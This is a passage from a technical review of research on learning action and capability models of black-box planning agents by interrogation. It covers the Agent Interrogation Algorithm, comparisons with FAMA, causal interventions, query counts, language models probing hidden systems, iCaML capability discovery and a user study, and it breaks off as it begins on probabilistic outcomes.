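The algorithm begins with preconditions because, as Verma and Srivastava prove, no question can separate two models that differ only in an effect while every other slot is empty. The first run rules out the precondition "the truck must not be there". The second run fails, and the interrogator compares it with the first to find that the truck was the cause. The third run does the same for the package.

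The fourth run needs an impossible start state. If the simulator rejects that state, the interrogator can't determine whether the package must be out of the truck or this doesn't matter, so it keeps both versions as functionally equivalent.

The program can determine the effects of loading without new runs because it stores the agent's answers and can reuse the final state of the first run. The package was not in the truck before loading but was afterwards, so loading makes "the package is in the truck" true. The package was at l1 before but not afterwards, so loading makes "the package is at l1" false. The truck was at l1 both times, which rules out "becomes false" but leaves "becomes true" and "no change". These two are equivalent when loading requires the truck to be at l1 already.

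Verma and Srivastava settle such ties in the 2020 paper with a convention that an action makes a statement true only if it was false before, and false only if it was true before. In Satellite, a benchmark about satellites taking pictures, the tie occurs 12 times. Without the convention, the algorithm would return 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 models that all behave the same way, instead of giving the user a single readable entry for each action.

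### What the theorem guarantees

Verma and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's own. They prove this mainly by showing that the algorithm never discards a correct partial model.

The two rival models come from the same partial model, whose filled slots are all correct, and they differ in one slot. They therefore predict the same states until the last action of the plan, and everything they predict up to then is true of the agent. If the agent completes the plan and one rival predicts the last step incorrectly, the mistake must be in the slot under test. The filled slots of the remaining rival are again all correct, so the same argument applies to the next slot. Each round fills at least one slot, either by discarding a rival or by finding the cause of a failure, and the number of slots is finite, so the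 process must end.

The theorem depends on the pool of start states, though the pool doesn't appear in its statement. The proof works only if the planner finds a distinguishing query whenever one exists. In the 2024 report, Verma and Srivastava prove this for a given start state, but the program can only try the start states in its pool. For the experiments, the agent took random walks in a simulated environment, and the researchers kept at most 60 states per domain. According to the code page, AAIR-lab's *Agent Interrogation Algorithm (AIA)*, the program reads about 60 states from a file prepared in advance.

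If none of these states leads to a question that separates two models, the program keeps both and treats them as equivalent, even if a 61st state would have distinguished them. Diagnosing a failure also requires a stored state in which the failed action works, and the proof assumes that the pool contains one. Random walks might never reach such a state for an unusual action, such as opening a door that needs three different keys.

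How much the choice of start states in the pool matters depends on the domain. The pool doesn't have to contain the exact state that a test needs, because a plan can lead there from another state. If a truck can always drive back, a few start states can serve for many tests. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so the pool has to include enough states from before that mistake. The model must also already contain the effects that the plan relies on, or the "unknown" predicate will interfere with planning.

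In the 2020 version, Verma and Srivastava generated start states with more and more objects until they found a distinguishing query, rather than choosing from a fixed pool. Seven or eight objects were always enough. This method fits the theorem better because the program can keep looking, but it requires a simulator that accepts newly made states.

In the later experiments, a pool of 60 states was enough to recover the correct model in all ten domains. The researchers could check this because they had the true models. A user with a real black-box agent would see only the models that survived, and could not tell from them if the pool was too small. The user could repeat the interrogation with a larger pool to see whether the result changes, but an unchanged result would not prove the model right.

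The 2024 report makes the stronger claim that the learned models are "causally accurate". Verma and Srivastava illustrate it with a case like the full tank, in which every recorded drive happens to start from a location painted blue. An interrogator can start the robot at a location of another colour to test whether the colour matters. Verma and Srivastava then prove that the learned model implies exactly the same causes and effects as the agent's own.

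This proof assumes that the two models have exactly the same slots filled in the same way, but the earlier theorem guarantees only functional equivalence, which is weaker. For example, the version of load_truck that also requires the package not to be in the truck behaves like the plain version from ordinary states. But it adds a cause, because it implies that putting a package in the truck is enough to stop the robot from loading it. The causal claim seems right if the simulator accepts every start state that the interrogator needs. With a stricter simulator, the learned model could predict every ordinary run correctly and still give a wrong reason why an action failed.

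### Results on known models

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten domains from the International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, Logistics, Satellite and the card game Freecell, with ten problems per domain. In each test, the agent followed one of the competition's models, which the researchers hid from the algorithm. The algorithm recovered the correct model every time, using between 17 and 535 questions depending on the domain. Finding a question took a few hundredths of a second or less on average, except in Freecell, where it took more than two seconds.

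These tests confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold. The agents followed STRIPS-like rules exactly, and the interrogator had all the predicates used in those rules. The tests are a good check on the proofs and the program, but they can't show what happens when a robot's behaviour can't be described with the interrogator's predicates.

The researchers measured accuracy as the share of slots with the correct value. The algorithm fills a slot only when it has evidence for the value, so the number of filled slots gives a running estimate of accuracy. A user can therefore track the interrogation's progress without having the true model.

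But the measure weights every slot equally. Logistics has 216 slots, so a model with a single mistake scores 99.5%. If the mistake is that load_truck doesn't require the package to be present, the model predicts that the robot can load packages from across town. A score slightly below 100% could therefore mislead a manager who wants to know whether a plan will work.

### The comparison with FAMA

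The researchers also compared the algorithm with FAMA, the program by Aineto and colleagues that uses a planner to edit a draft model until it fits the recorded examples. FAMA received randomly generated traces, each with a start state, three actions and a final state. The longest plans in the algorithm's own questions also had three actions.

FAMA sometimes got close to the correct model faster, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as the researchers added traces, until it ran out of memory. They attribute the oscillation to gaps in the data. When the traces don't show everything an action can do, FAMA's planner can fill the gaps with preconditions or effects that fit the examples but are wrong, and a new trace can lead it to different mistakes. A user without the true model would not know when to stop adding traces. The Agent Interrogation Algorithm's accuracy settled at 100%, and it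 took less time per question.

FAMA failed in four of the ten domains because of limitations unrelated to whether a program asks questions or only watches, so those results are weak evidence of how well it learns from ordinary traces. It ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman, and on Logistics it produced an incorrect planning problem. It could not learn the correct model of Termes because some actions require a statement to be false, and FAMA assumes that preconditions are never negative.

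The other six domains don't isolate the value of asking questions either, because the two programs differed in both their data and how they learned from it. A better test would have been to give FAMA the traces that the algorithm's questions produced, or to give the algorithm random questions. If FAMA had stopped oscillating with those traces, we would know that the choice of questions made the difference.

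FAMA was the only method in the comparison that learns from traces, so the experiments also don't support the 2024 report's suggestion that other such methods, including Stern and Juba's, oscillate in the same way. With noise-free traces, Stern and Juba's cautious model never gets worse as more are added, because it only removes false preconditions and adds real effects. The oscillation is better evidence against FAMA's way of filling gaps than against learning from observation in general.

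### From images to predicates

The last experiments used Sokoban and Doors, two games from PDDLGym, a collection of simulators built from planning problems. In Doors, a player collects keys to get through locked rooms. The simulators returned each state as an image, so the researchers had to write a classifier for each predicate. The algorithm recovered the correct model of both games.

According to Marpally, the classifiers didn't need a neural network because both games take place on a grid and each kind of object looks different. The program found the edges of the squares in the image, then compared the colours or shapes in each square with pictures of the possible objects. If a square contained the player, the program recorded that the player was there. Marpally assumed that the classifiers made no mistakes.

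The program also had to tell whether an action had failed. It counted an action as a failure if the states before and after it were the same. This works for these games, where an impossible move changes nothing, but it could be wrong for another agent. For example, if a delivery robot can sound its horn but the vocabulary has no predicate for noise, the interrogator would conclude that the horn never works.

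The true models contain a few predicates used only to draw the image. For simplicity, Marpally also put these into the model at the start, so the interrogator had to learn the rules of the games but not every detail of the simulators' files.

Real cameras and classifiers make mistakes, and the algorithm has little protection against them. Suppose the robot loads a package correctly, but the classifier classifies it as still on the dock. The algorithm would discard the correct effect and every full model that contains it. It never restores a discarded value, so later correct images would not repair the model. Verma and colleagues leave noisy classifiers to future work.

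## Which kinds of question are needed, and how many?

Every question in the Agent Interrogation Algorithm is about what happens when the agent runs a given plan from a given state. An interrogator could also ask why an action failed, or whether the agent can get from one state to another. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) compares how much work different questions create for the agent and the interrogator.

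### Outcomes, reasons and destinations

Suppose the truck is at l1, the package is somewhere else, and the interrogator tells the robot to load the package. This is a plan-outcome query, and the robot answers that it completed no steps and the state did not change. To answer such a query, the robot only has to try the plan, which takes at most as many actions as the plan contains. The interrogator has more to do, because it needs further trials to find out that loading failed because the package was not at l1.

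An action-precondition query uses the same start state and plan, but if an action fails, the answer must also give that action's preconditions. Verma and Srivastava calculate that two of these queries per action would be enough. One makes the action fail, to get its preconditions, and the other lets it succeed, to show its effects. Logistics has six actions, so it would take 12 queries, whereas the Agent Interrogation Algorithm used 68.

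Two queries can be too few, because a single successful run doesn't reveal an effect that was already true before the run. If the hazard lights are already on, for example, the run can't show that an action switches them on. A third query that starts with the lights off would reveal this. Even with the extra query, the total would depend only on the number of actions, not on the size of the vocabulary.

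This saving means more work for the agent. If it can find out what an action does only by trying it, it has to try the action in every possible state before it can list the preconditions. If 30 yes-or-no statements describe the state, there could be over a billion states. Verma and Srivastava prove that both kinds of query are easy to answer for an agent that stores all its possible transitions in a searchable table, but they add that agents in simulators almost never have such a table.

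Their formula for the answer also contains a mistake. A statement counts as a precondition only if the action works in every state where the statement is true. Loading can fail even when the truck is in place, because the package may be missing, so the formula would give no preconditions for load_truck. The mistake is easy to fix by dropping that requirement, but the agent still has to search all the states.

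Action-precondition queries would also require the interrogator to trust the reasons the agent gives, whereas it can see outcomes for itself in the simulator. Verma and Srivastava did not test how well these queries work in practice, and left those experiments to future work.

In their work on capabilities, Verma and colleagues give the agent a sequence of states, called waypoints, and ask it to get from each one to the next. The agent must find its own way, so it needs a planner or a policy that can pursue a goal. If it succeeds, the interrogator learns that the robot can get the package from l1 to l2, but not what each action required. A failure is harder to interpret, because there may be no way to reach the next waypoint, or the robot's planner may have failed to find one. These queries are a poor way to learn the load_truck action, but they suit a user who wants to know what the robot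 can achieve and doesn't mind how.

### Why interrogation can find causes

Verma and Srivastava give an example similar to the full tank, in which a delivery robot has only ever carried blue crates. An interrogator can give it a red crate to see whether color matters.

To show that this makes the learned model causal, they use definitions by Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern. A causal model has a set of variables and, for each one, a function that computes its value from the others. An intervention sets a variable directly, overriding its function, and leaves the other functions alone. A fact is a cause of an outcome if both are true, changing the fact while holding certain others fixed would change the outcome, and no part of the fact is superfluous. The package's presence at l1 is a cause of the robot being able to load it, because loading fails if we take the package away and change nothing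 else. A full tank is not a cause, since loading still works after we drain half of it.

Standard causal diagrams don't represent time or an agent's decisions, so Verma and Srivastava add both in what they call a dynamic causal decision network. For each time step, the network has a node for the state, a node for the decision to run an action, and a yes-or-no node for whether the action can run. Arrows lead from the state to the "can run" node, and from the "can run" and decision nodes to the next state. An action's preconditions are then the causes of its "can run" node, and its effects are the changes that follow when the action can run and the agent decides to run it.

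The interrogator intervenes by choosing the start state, which reveals preconditions, and by ordering the agent to run an action, which reveals effects. Some changes to the start state, such as draining the tank, affect only one statement. Others have to affect more than one, since a package that is no longer at l1 must be somewhere else. Verma and Srivastava call the first kind hard interventions and the second kind soft interventions, and the algorithm uses both.

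A passive learner can't choose the start states, so if every recorded drive stays within one city, it can't tell whether the robot can leave. Some programs try to avoid false preconditions by removing any statement that no action changes, such as the colour of a crate. Verma and Srivastava point out that this stops working once an action can repaint things. This method would also remove real preconditions, such as a road between two places.

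They go too far, though, when they cite Pearl for the view that nobody can learn a causal model from observation alone. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) explains that observation can settle the direction of some causal arrows if there are no hidden common causes and the correlations reflect the causal structure. For example, when two unrelated causes share an effect, the correlations differ from those of a simple chain. But a chain from A through B to C produces the same correlations as the reverse chain, so telling them apart requires an intervention.

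Their benchmark shows how much interventions can add. Each test hides a causal network of four to seven variables and supplies 15 to 50 observations. A classical algorithm called PC scored 13.6% for recovering the arrows from observations alone, and 42.7% when it could also set a few variables and watch the others. (The score combines the share of its arrows that were right with the share of the true arrows it found.)

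The formal argument for the blue crates also has a gap. Verma and Srivastava treat statements that no action changes as background variables, and they define interventions only on the other variables. The crate's colour is normally a background variable, so the definition doesn't cover their own example. In practice the interrogator can still pick a start state with a red crate, so this looks like a fault in the formalism, not in the method.

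### How many questions the algorithm asked

The number of slots is twice the number of predicates times the number of actions, counting each way of filling in a predicate with an action's parameters, such as at(?p, ?l), as a separate predicate. The table compares this number with the number of questions Verma and colleagues report for their algorithm.

| | Predicates | Actions | Slots | Questions | Questions per slot |
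|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gripper** | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 | 0.57 |
| **Logistics** | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 | 0.31 |
| **Rovers** | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 | 0.25 |
| **Barman** | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 | 0.13 |
| **Freecell** | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 | 0.27 |
| **Sokoban** | 35 | 3 | 210 | 201 | 0.96 |
| **Doors** | 10 | 2 | 40 | 252 | 6.30 |

In all ten domains from the planning competition, the algorithm asked fewer questions than there were slots. One run can fill several slots because it shows what happened to every statement. The larger domains also tended to need fewer questions per slot, which is encouraging for assessing complicated agents.

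Of the two image-based games, Sokoban needed almost one question per slot. Doors needed more questions than Logistics or Sokoban, although its model is the second smallest in the table. Verma and colleagues write that they "never generate so many queries" as there are slots, but their results show that this is true of the competition domains and not of Doors.

The paper doesn't explain why Doors took 252 questions. The algorithm compares three values for each slot in pairs, so comparing every pair once across 40 slots takes at most 120 questions. Diagnosing failures probably accounts for some of the rest, since the program may have to try an action in many stored states before it finds one that works. It may also have kept several models that it couldn't tell apart and repeated its comparisons for each. Either way, a user who allowed one question per slot would have run out long before the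 end.

### Why the number stays manageable

Learning theory helps explain these counts. In a membership query, the learner picks an example and asks whether it belongs to an unknown set. "Does load_truck work in this state?" is a membership query about the set of states that satisfy the preconditions.

Logistics has six actions and 18 predicates. If the interrogator already has one state in which an action works, it can change one statement at a time, as the algorithm does when it diagnoses a failure. Each trial shows whether the changed statement is a precondition. If the action still works, the interrogator has seen it run with the statement both true and false, which is enough to determine the action's effect on that statement. This requires 1 + 18 = 19 trials per action, or 114 for all six. In general, A actions and P predicates require A × (P + 1) trials, so the number per action is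 linear in P.

The algorithm used only 68 questions for Logistics, presumably because its start states differ in many statements at once, so a single success can rule out several preconditions. By the same formula, Sokoban should need 108 trials and Doors 22. The algorithm used well over both figures, probably because these simulators don't let the interrogator change one statement at a time. In Sokoban, for instance, the player can't leave one square without appearing on another.

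The linear count also depends on having a state in which the action works. Without one, the interrogator may have to find one by trial and error. If an action needs all 18 statements to have particular values, only one of the 2<sup>18</sup> = 262,144 combinations works, and every failure looks the same. An action that works only in rare circumstances could therefore require far more questions than its number of slots suggests.

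Preconditions also have to be a list of conditions joined by "and". Suppose the robot can load a heavy package if there is a ramp or a forklift, and the first working state has both. Loading still works if only one of them is removed, so an interrogator that changes one thing at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. It would have to remove both together, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of alternatives.

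Chance and hidden information also invalidate the count, but for a simpler reason. If loading sometimes fails with no visible cause, a single trial is inconclusive and the interrogator has to repeat it.

The word "linear" also makes the result sound a little better than it is, because P depends on how many parameters the actions have. A two-place predicate such as at(?x, ?y) can be filled in nine ways with three parameters, but 36 ways with six.

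Learning theorists also study a more powerful kind of question, the equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a complete answer and receives either "yes" or an example that the answer gets wrong (Angluin, 1990, *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*). If an action's preconditions are joined by "and", the learner can begin by requiring every predicate to be both true and false, so that its model never allows the action. The first counterexample is a state where the action works, which removes half of these requirements, and each later one removes at least one more. With 18 predicates, the learner therefore needs at most 19 counterexamples. This is the elimination rule of Stern and Juba, with a helper who supplies only cases that the current model gets wrong.

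Angluin shows that learning from equivalence queries remains feasible when each condition in the list allows up to a fixed number of alternatives, such as "ramp or forklift". But she proves that no method using only these queries can efficiently learn finite automata (machines with a limited number of internal states) or arbitrary combinations of "and" and "or". This is a good reason to keep the model's language simple, even if it then can't describe some agents exactly.

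A black-box agent can't answer an equivalence query, because it would have to compare the proposed model with everything it can do. An interrogator could approximate one by giving the agent random tasks until the model makes a wrong prediction. If the model makes none, it is probably good for tasks of that sort, but a rare error could still go undetected.

There is a lower limit on the number of questions as well. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, compute it by dividing the information needed to pick out one candidate by the most information a single answer can carry:

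```
questions  ≥  log₂(number of candidates) / log₂(number of possible answers)
```

For the 7<sup>108</sup> candidate models of Logistics, the numerator is about 303 bits. An interrogator that received only yes-or-no answers would need at least 304 questions in the worst case. A plan-outcome query also returns the final state. If that state carries 18 bits, one for each predicate, the minimum falls to 17 questions. The algorithm's 68 questions are about four times that minimum, which seems respectable for a method that works on one slot at a time.

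### When a language model asks the questions

Language models can also investigate a black box, and they don't need a fixed list of slots. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested whether language models learn more from questions they choose than from examples they are given. The researchers mainly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 100 small programs that transform lists of numbers, 46 formal languages (rules for which strings of letters are allowed), and equations that describe a shopper's preferences.

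With passive data, GPT-4o reached its best performance at about 10 examples and did not improve when given up to 100. Statistical programs designed for each task kept improving with more examples, so the extra data contained useful information. In one test, the hidden program returned the third number in a list. GPT-4o answered that the program sorted the list first and then returned the third number. The first example ruled this out, because the program had returned 5, the smallest number in that list.

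Geng and colleagues examined 20 of the worst failures for each type of black box. For the programs, 17 came from overcomplicated guesses like this one. For the equations, 16 came from ignoring the data.

GPT-4o improved when it could ask up to 50 rounds of its own questions after seeing 10 initial examples. It also scored higher when it could analyse the data freely every five questions than when it asked questions without writing down any reasoning. On a scale of 0 to 100, its score rose from 43.4 to 50.8 on programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on formal languages.

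The chosen questions were not always more informative in themselves, since the statistical programs did not consistently benefit from GPT-4o's questions and answers. GPT-4o did worse when it received the same record as passive data than when it had asked the questions. Geng and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from testing one's own guesses. But the passive version also lacked the written analysis that had accompanied the questions, which may explain part of the difference. The advantage disappeared in a fourth task, about the rules of a board game, where each question required the model to set up a position and choose a move.

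Other benchmarks show similar results for somewhat newer models. In the tests by Deb and colleagues, where interventions tripled the PC algorithm's score, GPT-5.4's score rose only from 22.6% to 22.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 36.1% to 31.7%. Random guessing scored 23.6%.

Yin and colleagues let three models from 2025 ask ten questions about hidden circuits and ciphers. The models did about equally well whether they saw each answer immediately or all the answers at the end, which suggests that they were not using the answers to choose better questions. In one case, o4-mini investigated a circuit with eight inputs by setting them all to zero and then switching on one at a time, with one extra test of two together. It got every test item wrong. Yin and colleagues call this strategy inefficient, but they recommend almost the same sequence for simple circuits in their appendix. The questions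 may have been reasonable, and o4-mini may have drawn the wrong conclusions from the answers.

The latest models do better, though they are far from reliable. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), models have to rebuild a hidden circuit from experiments on its pins. Claude Opus 5.5 fully succeeded in 21 of 54 attempts and GPT-6-Astra in 20, with medians of 49 and 55 calls to the testing tool. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 104 calls in a typical attempt and succeeded only twice. Each call could test many inputs, so these figures are not comparable with the question counts for planning domains.

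## Can the model describe what an agent can achieve?

A user with a complete and correct action model knows how the world responds to each move the agent can make. But people usually give an agent a whole job, and whether it finishes depends on how well it combines its moves.

Suppose a household robot can grip objects and drive, and its owner tells it to tidy a room by putting the toys in a box. A chair blocks the box. The robot arrives carrying a toy, puts it down to move the chair, and then goes for the nearest loose object, which is the toy. It picks up the toy, meets the chair again, and repeats this until its battery runs out. A second robot has the same gripper and wheels but a better planner, so it moves the chair first.

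The Agent Interrogation Algorithm would return the same model for both robots, because it specifies which actions they run and never requires them to plan. Even if the model were sound and complete, the owner couldn't tell from it which robot to buy.

A planner could use the action model to find a plan for tidying the room, and even the first robot would succeed if someone gave it that plan step by step. So the model shows that the job is possible with these moves, but not whether the robot will manage it when the owner just asks for a tidy room.

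*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma et al., 2021; final version 2022), the paper on vocabularies and simulators, distinguishes between an agent's actions and its capabilities. Actions are the moves the agent can choose from, and capabilities are what it can bring about with its own planning or policy. A software update can change the capabilities without changing the actions. A capability model has preconditions and effects, like an action model, but each entry describes a change the agent can bring about without specifying which actions it will use.

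### From keystrokes to capabilities

The main example is a video game like *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, has to defeat a monster called Ganon, get a key and escape through a door. The agent sees pixels and can press five keyboard keys. Four of them turn or move Link, and the fifth, E, picks up the key, kills Ganon or opens the door, depending on what Link is facing.

When the user's vocabulary is coarse, a capability can be easier to describe than the actions behind it. The vocabulary here has predicates for where things are, whether Ganon is alive and what Link is next to, but none for the direction Link is facing. If Link is next to Ganon, pressing E kills Ganon only when Link faces the right way. The same action in the same described state can therefore have two different results, so no STRIPS entry for E can be right. "Defeat Ganon" doesn't have this problem, because a competent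 agent turns Link to face Ganon first.

To find the capabilities, the algorithm, iCaML, first gives the agent random tasks, each with a start state and a goal state, and records the states the agent passes through. It translates these into the user's vocabulary and drops any state that looks the same as the one before. Here is a short run, adapted from slides by Verma and colleagues:

| What happens in the game | What the vocabulary shows |
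|---|---|
| **Link is next to Ganon but facing away** | Link in cell 6-3, Ganon in cell 5-3, Ganon alive, Link next to Ganon |
| **Link turns to face Ganon** | no change |
| **Link kills Ganon** | Link in cell 6-3, cell 5-3 empty |
| **Link steps forward** | Link in cell 5-3 |

The trace contains two changes that the vocabulary can express, so the algorithm stores two candidate capabilities, one for killing Ganon and one for moving to the next cell. It drafts a description of each by listing whatever changed as an effect and using Stern and Juba's elimination rule to remove the preconditions that the trace contradicts.

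The algorithm then replaces the objects in each draft with numbered variables and merges drafts that match. Killing Ganon in another part of the grid therefore counts as the same capability. With more readable names than the algorithm gives, the finished entry looks like this:

```
(:capability defeat
   :parameters   (?p ?here ?m ?there)
   :precondition (and (at ?p ?here) (at ?m ?there)
                      (next_to ?m) (alive ?m))
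   :effect       (and (not (alive ?m)) (not (at ?m ?there))
                      (not (next_to ?m)) (clear ?there)))
```

A draft can still contain the same kinds of errors as any model learned from traces, so the algorithm goes through the slots one at a time and looks for distinguishing queries, as the Agent Interrogation Algorithm does.

The steps of these plans are now capabilities, and the agent has no instruction called "defeat", so the algorithm gives the agent a sequence of states to reach instead. It uses the draft descriptions to predict the state after each step and converts each prediction into a state of the simulator. Suppose the plan is to go to the door and open it without the key. The agent reaches the door but can't reach the state where the door is open, so the interrogator records that the agent completed one step.

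To find out whether Ganon must be alive, the algorithm can compare a version of the entry that requires him to be alive with one that requires him to be dead. It starts the game with Link next to a living Ganon and asks the agent to reach the same state without Ganon. The agent succeeds, which rules out the second version.

*User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (Srivastava and Verma, 2025) lists a "sampler" as an extra input, needed to convert a predicted state into a simulator state. The sampler picks a simulator state that matches a list of statements. For example, "Link is next to the key" fits several simulator states in which Link faces different ways, and the sampler has to choose one. An agent that can get next to the key might still fail the test if its policy always leaves Link facing a different way from the one the sampler chose.

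### How large is a capability?

The vocabulary also determines how much a single capability covers. If the tidying robot's owner supplies a predicate for each toy's position, each moved toy is a separate change. The looping robot will then have capabilities for picking up a toy and putting it down, much like the entries in its action model. If the only predicate is "the room is tidy", the better robot has one capability for the whole job, and the looping robot has none.

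The implementation also lets the user control this by listing properties of interest, such as having the key. The program then looks for capabilities that help to achieve them. In the Zelda game, it found six capabilities: going next to Ganon, going next to the key, going next to the door, defeating Ganon, picking up the key, and opening the door. Going next to the key can take many single-cell moves, each of which changes Link's position in the user's vocabulary. The published algorithm would treat each of these moves as a separate candidate, so the longer capabilities presumably come from the list of properties.

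The method therefore partly answers the objection about action models. It can reveal that a robot fails to tidy rooms, but only if the user has thought to make tidiness visible as a single change or to list it as a property of interest. A user who already has that question could also test the robot directly, by starting the simulator with an untidy room and asking for a tidy one. The method is most useful for finding capabilities that the user would not have thought to ask about.

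### What the theorems guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove four results about the capability model.

| Guarantee | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Every visible change in the traces is an example of some capability in the model. |
| **Maximal consistency** | Any extra precondition or effect would conflict with a run that some agent with the same traces could produce. |
| **Realizability** | Wherever a capability's preconditions hold, some sequence of actions leads to its effects. |
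| **Discovery in the limit** | As the number of random traces grows without end, the probability of finding every capability approaches 1. |

All four assume that outcomes are deterministic, that the user's vocabulary can express the agent's capabilities, and that the environment is fully observable and does not change over time. Later work allows outcomes to depend on chance.

The proofs also need a condition called local connectivity, which means that if two raw states look the same in the user's vocabulary, some sequence of actions leads from each to the other. In the Zelda game, this holds for states that differ only in the direction Link is facing, because pressing a direction key turns him on the spot. Under this condition, an agent that has defeated Ganon from one raw state can also do so from any other state that looks the same, by first getting to the original state and then repeating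 what it did.

The condition can fail if, for example, the vocabulary for describing a delivery robot has no predicate for fuel. Suppose the robot has delivered a package by truck from l1 to l2 with fuel in the tank. The learned description might be that the robot can make this delivery whenever the truck and the package are at l1. But if the tank is empty and l1 has no pump, no sequence of actions will move the truck, so the description is wrong. Such cases would be hard for a user to check for, because they depend on what the vocabulary leaves out.

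A more serious weakness of realizability is that its definition requires only that a suitable sequence of actions exists, not that the agent's own planner will find it. An agent that searches every possibility will find one given enough time, but the tidying robot may not. Some sequence of grips and drives tidies the room, so "tidy the room" would count as realizable even for the robot that goes round in circles. The theorem therefore covers what the actions make possible, which an action model already shows. The evidence about the agent's own planning comes from its traces and answers, and it extends to untried cases only if the agent behaves consistently in states that look alike to the user.

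The guarantee of discovery requires every capability to have some chance of appearing in the traces, and it does not specify how many traces are enough. If a capability appears in one trace in a hundred, there is a 37% chance that it will appear in none of 100 independent traces, and a 0.7% chance that it will appear in none of 500. A capability's absence from the model is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks it, unless the traces are numerous and varied.

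### Tests on game-playing agents

The researchers tested iCaML on Zelda and three other grid games. In Cook-Me-Pasta the player combines ingredients in the right order, in Escape the player pushes blocks into holes to reach cheese, and in Snowman the player assembles a snowman from three pieces, carrying one at a time. They made the games deterministic, for example by keeping the monsters still.

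In the experiments, search agents looked for a route with A*, a standard search algorithm, and policy agents followed rules that the researchers had written by hand. The method is also meant for agents with learned policies, but none of the test agents had one.

Both the policy agents and the search agents needed more questions on larger grids. The policy agents almost always needed more questions than the search agents, because many of the requested states were not on the route their policy would take. However, the policy agents answered each question faster, since following a policy takes less time than searching.

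Those failed requests are the most interesting part of the result because one kind of agent could reach states that the other could not, even though both had the same keys to press. An action model would miss this difference. The researchers compared only the number of questions and the time per question. Comparing the two learned models would have shown whether the method picks up such a difference and describes it in a way that a user would notice.

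Accuracy was also hard to measure because nobody had a true capability model for comparison. In an earlier version of the paper, Verma and colleagues checked whether every change in the recorded traces matched a learned capability, and found no exceptions. This confirms that the program fits the data it learned from. A more informative test would have given the agent new tasks and checked whether the model predicted which ones the agent could do. The traces were also sparse, since each came from the solution to a single randomly generated game. The experiments therefore can't show how many capabilities the program would miss in practice.

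### The user study

To test whether capability descriptions help people, the researchers recruited 108 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly split them into two groups of 54. Everyone read the rules of the Zelda game. One group then read descriptions of the five keys, and the other read descriptions of the six learned capabilities, translated into plain English using templates. The participants received no other training.

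The participants first chose a short name for each description from a list. They then answered the same five questions. Each question showed two pictures of the game and asked how Link could get from the first situation to the second, with five possible answers. The answers were sequences of keystrokes for one group and sequences of capabilities for the other. A sixth question contained its own answer, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong. That left 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. (The paper gives the number of discarded responses as 23, but these figures imply 24.)

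The capability group answered faster and gave more correct answers. The difference in average time was statistically significant for all five questions (p < 0.05). The researchers reported a significance test only for the times, so the evidence is stronger for speed than for accuracy.

The capability group also did well at choosing names. For four of the six capabilities, all 43 participants chose the right name. For going next to the door, 91% were right and the rest chose "go next to wall". For picking up the key, 84% were right and the rest chose "break key". But the list had only eight names, and six of them were correct for one of the capabilities, so participants could have found many of the answers by elimination.

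Verma and colleagues later cited this study in a 2023 presentation as the reason to learn capability descriptions at all, and Verma's 2024 dissertation lists the study's finding among its main results. The study does support the modest claim that people find it easier to plan in large steps than in keystrokes. In a sample question, one of the keystroke answers is 13 key presses long and requires the reader to track which way Link is facing, which is harder to follow than "Go next to the key, then pick it up."

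That advantage comes from having larger steps, and a handwritten list of capabilities would have it too. The study had no comparison group using such a list, so it doesn't show how much the learned descriptions contributed. Participants also chose names for the capabilities from a list the researchers wrote, and the survey used those names in later questions. Someone who had picked "Defeat Ganon" could combine that name with the rules of the game and might not need the learned preconditions and effects. The algorithm would call that capability something like c4.

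More importantly, the participants did not have to work out what a particular agent would fail to do. Any competent player of the game has all six capabilities, whereas the owner of the looping robot needs to find out that it can't do something that looks easy. A study could test this by showing people the capability models of two agents with the same five keys but different planners, and asking which agent will fail at a given task. It could also include a model with a mistake, to see whether the descriptions make people too confident.

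Which language to use for these descriptions is also an open question. The study compared two sets of descriptions, both in the form "if this holds, then that happens." Srivastava and Verma list two questions for future work: how interpretable other forms are, such as temporal logic, and which of them suits which user.

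## How are uncertain outcomes learned?

Even when everything is in place, a robot's action can turn out differently from one attempt to the next. In the running example of their 2023 paper, Verma and colleagues describe a café robot with an instruction called pick-item. The robot picks up the item in 70% of its attempts. In 20% it loses its charge, and in the remaining 10% nothing changes. PPDDL, a version of PDDL with probabilities, can express this in one entry:

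```
(:capability pick-item
   :parameters   (?place ?item)
   :precondition (and (robot-at ?place) (at ?place ?item)
                      (has-charge) (empty-arm))
   :effect       (probabilistic
                    0.7 (and (holding ?item) (not (empty-arm))
                             (not (at ?place ?item)))
                    0.2 (not (has-charge))
                    0.1 (and)))
```

Exactly one of the three outcomes happens each time, and the empty "and" means no change.

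The Agent Interrogation Algorithm could not learn this entry, because it discards a value after a single contrary answer and never restores it. If it tested the effect "the robot is holding the item" with one run, it would have a 30% chance of discarding the correct value. None of the algorithm's three values for the charge is correct, because the robot sometimes loses its charge and sometimes keeps it.

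Chance would also produce false preconditions. To diagnose a failure, the algorithm changes one statement at a time and infers that a statement is a precondition if changing it makes the action fail. Suppose it tests 20 irrelevant statements this way, such as whether there is a bowl on the next table, and treats "nothing changed" as a failure. Each test has a 10% chance of failing through bad luck, so the chance of at least one false precondition is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%.

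A single run rules out any model in which the observed outcome is impossible, but it can't rule out a model in which that outcome is one of several possibilities.

### Possible outcomes first, probabilities second

Because probabilities make the number of candidate models infinite, the 2023 algorithm, Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation or QACE, splits the work into two phases.

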